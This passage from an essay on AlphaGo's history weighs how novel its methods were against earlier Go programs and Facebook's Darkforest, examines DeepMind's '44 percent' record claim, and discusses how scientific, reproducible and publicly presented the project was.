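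AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge: the rules, how to score a finished game, and the fact that the board is a grid that can be rotated or reflected without changing how the rules apply. It had to learn everything else, including ladders, which handwritten code had worked out for the earlier networks. It learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

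The 40-day network also still needed the tree search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the program that had beaten Fan Hui. With five seconds of search per move, it was 5,185.

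## How much of AlphaGo was new, and was the project science?

Nearly every part of AlphaGo had a precedent in earlier Go programs or in machine learning, so people have disagreed since 2016 about how much DeepMind added. Silver called the project a "scientific investigation", but that is also open to doubt, because the team wanted to beat champions and a large company was paying for the work.

### Standard parts

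After the match in Seoul, Christof Koch wrote in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs". He attributed its strength to old machine-learning methods, superb software engineering and powerful but fairly ordinary hardware.

In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches a reinforcement learning course at Cornell, gives a milder verdict, calling AlphaGo's pieces "fairly standard" and noting that students in the course already know most of them. The value network, for example, learned by least squares, the usual way of fitting a curve to data.

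Petr Baudis, who co-wrote the Go program Pachi, had a similar reaction the day after the announcement. In the mailing list's discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues, he congratulated DeepMind but said he was "a bit disappointed" that it hadn't needed a new kind of model. He had wondered whether a program would need a network that could learn small repeated calculations, for example to work out a capturing race.

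All of this fairly describes the separate parts. Dean does name one new idea, plugging the learned networks into the search, but that claim is too broad. The group's 2014 program already gave a deep network's move suggestions to a tree search, and Gelly and Silver had used a learned value function as a prior in 2007. An AI researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) also overlooked the 2014 program, calling AlphaGo "the first clear hybrid" of deep learning and search. No earlier Go program had a deep network that could judge who was winning well enough to improve a strong search.

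### What specialists had thought impossible

Silver and colleagues write that researchers had believed this kind of position evaluation to be "intractable" in Go. Maddison and colleagues had used the word "impossible" in 2014. Both papers cite Martin Müller's 2002 survey of computer Go for this, which is weak evidence of what many researchers thought twelve years later.

The mailing list is better evidence, because people there described their own doubts. In the thread that Coulom started on the day of the announcement, Hideki Kato said he had once imagined such a value network but hadn't thought anyone could train one in practice. Brian Sheppard had seen attempts at whole-board evaluation in Go, but none had made him confident that it could work inside Monte Carlo tree search. "I am blown away," he wrote. Ingo Althöfer found an email from almost a year earlier in which he had advised a colleague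 not to make deep networks a central topic of their research proposal. He called this advice the worst misjudgement of his mathematical life so far.

Sheppard's opinion carries extra weight because he wrote Maven, a Scrabble program that stopped its simulated games early and evaluated the position instead. Silver and colleagues cite this method as one of the models for AlphaGo's use of a value function. Sheppard thought the two cases weren't comparable. In Scrabble, the score so far is closely related to who will win, so the programmer has an evaluation function from the start, but Go had nothing similar. The AlphaGo team could copy the idea of using a value function at that point in the search, but they still had to create the function themselves.

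Other people also thought of training a value network. Jonas Kahn had suggested it on the list in January 2015, and a member recalled a year later that Detlef Schmicker had posted about trying it that February. DeepMind made it work, which meant finding a way to stop the network memorising its training games. That counts as a new result even though the idea was already around.

Specialists also disagreed about how much the result mattered. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, ranked it with the invention of Monte Carlo tree search. Simon Lucas, a researcher at the University of Essex, struggled to think of another mature, strongly contested AI problem where a new system had improved so much on the existing ones. Kato, despite his first reaction, asked a few days later why people cared so much. He thought AlphaGo had left the big problems unsolved, such as complex positions and double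 ko, in which two ko fights interact.

### The 44% record

Announcing AlphaGo on Google's blog in January 2016, Hassabis wrote that the policy network predicted 57% of human moves and that "the previous record before AlphaGo was 44 percent". But the 2014 paper had reported 55% thirteen months earlier, and two of its co-authors, Silver and Huang, were leading the AlphaGo project.

In the *Nature* paper, Silver and colleagues compare their result with the best "from other research groups", which was 44.4% "at date of submission". The journal received the paper on 11 November 2015. As far as the published results show, the comparison is accurate with those two qualifications, but the announcement left both out.

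One could defend the announcement by counting the 2014 network as part of AlphaGo, as Silver does in his account. Clark and Storkey had released their 44% result a few days before the group's draft, so by that definition 44% was the record "before AlphaGo". A general reader would still have credited the new program with the whole rise from 44% to 57%, although all but about two points of it dated from 2014.

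Silver and colleagues chose a different baseline for playing strength. They compare their reinforced policy's results against Pachi with those of the group's own 2014 network, which had won 11% and which they call the "previous state-of-the-art". So they counted their earlier work as the state of the art in this comparison but excluded it from the other. I doubt they meant to hide anything, because they cite the 2014 paper and any specialist would have known its results. But the networks' results are easy to confuse. Dean, for example, gives the 11% as the score of AlphaGo's own imitation policy.

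### How close was Facebook?

Facebook had a rival program called Darkforest, which Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had been developing since May 2015. Their paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), describes a 12-layer network with 384 filters in most layers, three times as many as in DeepMind's 2014 network. Facebook's network predicted 57.1% of the moves in recent KGS games, and a wider version predicted 57.3%. Facebook had effectively matched AlphaGo at predicting moves, although the two companies used different test games.

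Tian and Zhu also trained some networks to predict the next three moves in the game instead of only the next one. They hoped this would make the networks learn plans. It raised the win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points but hardly changed the prediction accuracy. The table compares their best network with DeepMind's from 2014, both playing without search.

| Opponent | Rollouts per move | Maddison and colleagues | Tian and Zhu |
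|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% | 94.3% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% | 72.6% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% | 98.5% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% | 89.7% |

The Fuego rows make Darkforest look stronger than it was, because Tian and Zhu tested it against an older, weaker version of Fuego. Much of the improvement against Pachi probably came from the larger network. When they trained a smaller network with about as many weights as DeepMind's, it won 43% of games against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts, or 56% if Pachi wasn't allowed to search during its opponent's turn.

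Against people on KGS, Darkforest's best network held a stable rank of 3 dan without search, roughly the level of AlphaGo's policy network. With a tree search it reached 5 dan. It came third in the server's tournament for programs in January 2016, and Tian and Zhu say it would have won the tournament if a time-management fault hadn't made it lose a won game against Zen. It also split two games with a Korean professional 6 dan who gave it four handicap stones. Zen had beaten a former world champion with the same handicap in 2012, so Darkforest had not moved past the level that earlier programs had reached.

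AlphaGo had meanwhile beaten Fan Hui without a handicap. The value network explains only part of the difference between AlphaGo and Darkforest. Without that network, AlphaGo had the same main components as Darkforest, a deep policy network and rollouts, but it was still rated about 530 points above Zen. Tian and Zhu put Darkforest level with Zen. AlphaGo used 8 GPUs and 5 seconds per move in those tests, while Darkforest on KGS had 44 GPUs and 13 seconds. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different settings, but it suggests that how the parts were combined mattered a great deal.

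Darkforest's search kept only its network's top three or five moves and chose among them by the ordinary UCT rule, ignoring how strongly the network preferred each one. If the move that saved a group wasn't on that short list, the search never considered it, a weakness Tian and Zhu acknowledge. AlphaGo's search instead kept every legal move and used its network's probabilities to decide how soon to try each one.

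Tian and Zhu also built a fast rollout policy similar to AlphaGo's. Theirs predicted slightly more human moves (25.1% compared with 24.2%, though on different games), but their program played worse with it than with rollout rules taken from Pachi. Similarly, AlphaGo's reinforced policy network played better than the supervised one but made a worse prior for the search. Nobody could have worked out from the parts alone which combination would be strong, so I think Koch was wrong to treat the combination as mere engineering. Magnus Persson, who was writing his own Go program, said on the list that programmers often get stuck perfecting one module when they may need to add another.

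The combination also proved useful outside Go, which suggests it was more than a trick for playing one game. According to Dean, later programs that adapted AlphaGo's approach to particular problems, such as laying out chips and sorting data, improved on earlier results by 5 to 30%. Koch himself expected AlphaGo's methods, unlike Deep Blue's, to find many uses.

It is hard to say how long Facebook would have needed to catch up. In the version of their paper revised after AlphaGo's announcement, Tian and Zhu proposed adjusting the network whenever the search preferred a different move, which is close to how AlphaGo Zero learned a year and a half later. They also mentioned training a second model to evaluate positions, although by then they had read about AlphaGo's value network. Fotland predicted that several strong programs would be using very similar techniques within a year.

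The timing of Google's announcement caused some suspicion because the BBC had reported Facebook's progress the same day. Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote on the list that Google seemed to be responding to the publicity. Julian Schrittwieser of the AlphaGo team replied that the release date had been fixed for some weeks, and that a journalist had asked Facebook for comment the day before. The journal had accepted the paper on 5 January, which fits his account. Tian congratulated Huang and the rest of the team that evening.

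### A "scientific investigation"?

Silver used this phrase in an interview several years after the match, so it may be a flattering afterthought. But the same idea appears in the abstract of the 2014 paper, where Maddison and colleagues "investigate whether" deep convolutional networks can represent and learn knowledge of Go. The paper also names a strong program as the overarching goal, so the project had both a scientific question and a competitive aim by December 2014.

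AlphaGo's research question was a real one, since informed people expected the answer to be no. Koch saw little new in the method the team published, but called the description exhaustive. The team also removed parts of the program to measure what each contributed, and reported disappointing results as well as good ones. Hsu compares games with scientific experiments, because both let researchers study a piece of the world without all its complexity. The comparison fits well with the early work on AlphaGo, when the researchers used Go to find out what a deep network could learn.

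Baudis was less impressed by this side of the project and wrote that it "isn't a blue sky research at all". He guessed that DeepMind had been aiming at Go for most of its existence, because Silver had helped introduce RAVE to Go programs and Huang had written Erica, but he added that he didn't know how the company operated. His argument concerns the team's motives, and researchers who badly want a particular answer can still test it properly as long as other people can check their work.

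AlphaGo was difficult to check, however. Baudis asked how anyone could replicate it without Google's computers, and wrote that even a tenth of the self-play and training behind the value network would be a problem for an individual programmer. DeepMind didn't release the program's code either. Facebook opened Darkforest to the public in 2016, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, an essay on machine learning, Taylor (2016) worried more generally that the few corporations with enough data and computing power for such work were becoming more dominant.

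Outsiders could still check some of AlphaGo's parts. Tian and Zhu built their version of the fast rollout policy from the paper's description within weeks of its publication. Baudis said his remarks about Google's hardware weren't a criticism. He wrote that anyone who had tried to run a tree search on many machines knew how hard it was to benefit from them, and he thought the paper had understated how well AlphaGo's training used extra computing power.

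The competitive aim did get in the way of the science, at least until the match with Lee Sedol was over, because it restricted what the team would share. Huang told the list that, until AlphaGo had played Lee, "I'm not allowed to answer some of the interesting questions". Kato asked why Google hadn't published the records of the informal games against Fan Hui, since lost games are the most informative. The *Nature* paper gives the results of those games and analyses a single position from one of them, but it includes full records only of the five formal games, all of which AlphaGo won. The two informal games that AlphaGo lost would have been the obvious place for another researcher to start, but their records would also have been useful to Lee.

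The paper also declares that its authors had no competing financial interests, though all twenty gave Google or DeepMind as their address. That may have satisfied the journal's rules at the time, but their employer stood to gain if the project succeeded.

### The match as a test and as a show

The match in Seoul was a test that AlphaGo could have failed. Lee predicted that he would win five games to nil, or four to one on a bad day. Baudis said he would bet on Lee if Lee studied the weaknesses of Go programs. He expected AlphaGo to collapse in a confusing fight, as other programs did, because he saw nothing in the paper that would let it read out such fights properly. Lee's prediction was badly wrong, and AlphaGo handled enough fights well to win four of the five games.

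But a five-game match is a crude experiment. It can show that a program is very strong without showing why, and the team's internal tournaments gave far more information about the reasons. DeepMind also chose when to hold the match. Michael Markefka, another member of the list, reasoned that Google wouldn't have sought so much publicity unless it was convinced AlphaGo would succeed. If a laboratory announces a test only when it expects to pass, its public record will look better than its work as a whole.

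In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) used press reports, books, live broadcasts and documentaries to compare the public presentation of AlphaGo's match with that of Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. IBM and the media presented the chess match as a struggle between humanity and an obscure, humanlike machine. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent and unlike a human, and its match as a kind of cooperation. Bory concludes that AI companies mix storytelling, games and spectacle to promote their products as new.

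Calling AlphaGo "transparent" was an overstatement, because nobody outside the company could read its code. The cooperation was real, though, since Fan Hui had joined the team after losing to AlphaGo and helped look for its weaknesses. Minocher (2024) notes that scholars writing about AlphaGo tend to treat Go players as users on whom an algorithm acts, which doesn't describe Fan very well.

Bory's argument is about presentation. It is a good reason to be careful with words like "breakthrough" in anything the company wrote for the public, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measurements in the *Nature* paper, which appeared before the Seoul match.

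### Accounts given after the victory

Ten years later, Hassabis wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo had heralded the modern era of AI. Hsu, a historian, puts the turning point at AlexNet in 2012. AlexNet had also encouraged Silver to try deep learning on Go. Hassabis's title also links AlphaGo with biology, where DeepMind's best-known program is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Dean doesn't think AlphaFold inherited its ideas from AlphaGo, despite their similar names.

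Hassabis adds that AlphaGo's victory came a decade before many experts had thought possible. The *Nature* paper makes a similar statement and cites three sources, published in 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who said in 2000 or 2002 that a win over a professional was at least a decade away was right. The surprise on the mailing list was real, but the claim of a decade rests largely on the 2014 article in *Wired*, in which Coulom reluctantly guessed that it would take ten years.

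Success also affects which stories people remember and tell. If the network had lost to Graepel, or AlphaGo to Lee, far fewer interviewers would have asked Silver how the project began, and he might not have remembered his optimistic bet so fondly. His later claims about the first paper also describe an earlier and more complete success than the paper records. This needn't be dishonest, since people who know how a story ended naturally remember the steps that led there and forget the others.

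I would therefore rely on the papers and the mailing list for dates and results, and on the interviews mainly for what people hoped and why they joined. A recollection is more credible when it embarrasses the person telling it, especially if a document supports it, as with Althöfer's old email.

Accounts written at the time can also be inaccurate. The January 2016 announcement describes networks with 12 layers and a tournament of 500 games, while the *Nature* paper reports 13 layers for the policy network and 495 games. Later historians make mistakes too. Hsu writes that AlphaGo Zero trained first against AlphaGo and then against itself, but it trained only against itself.
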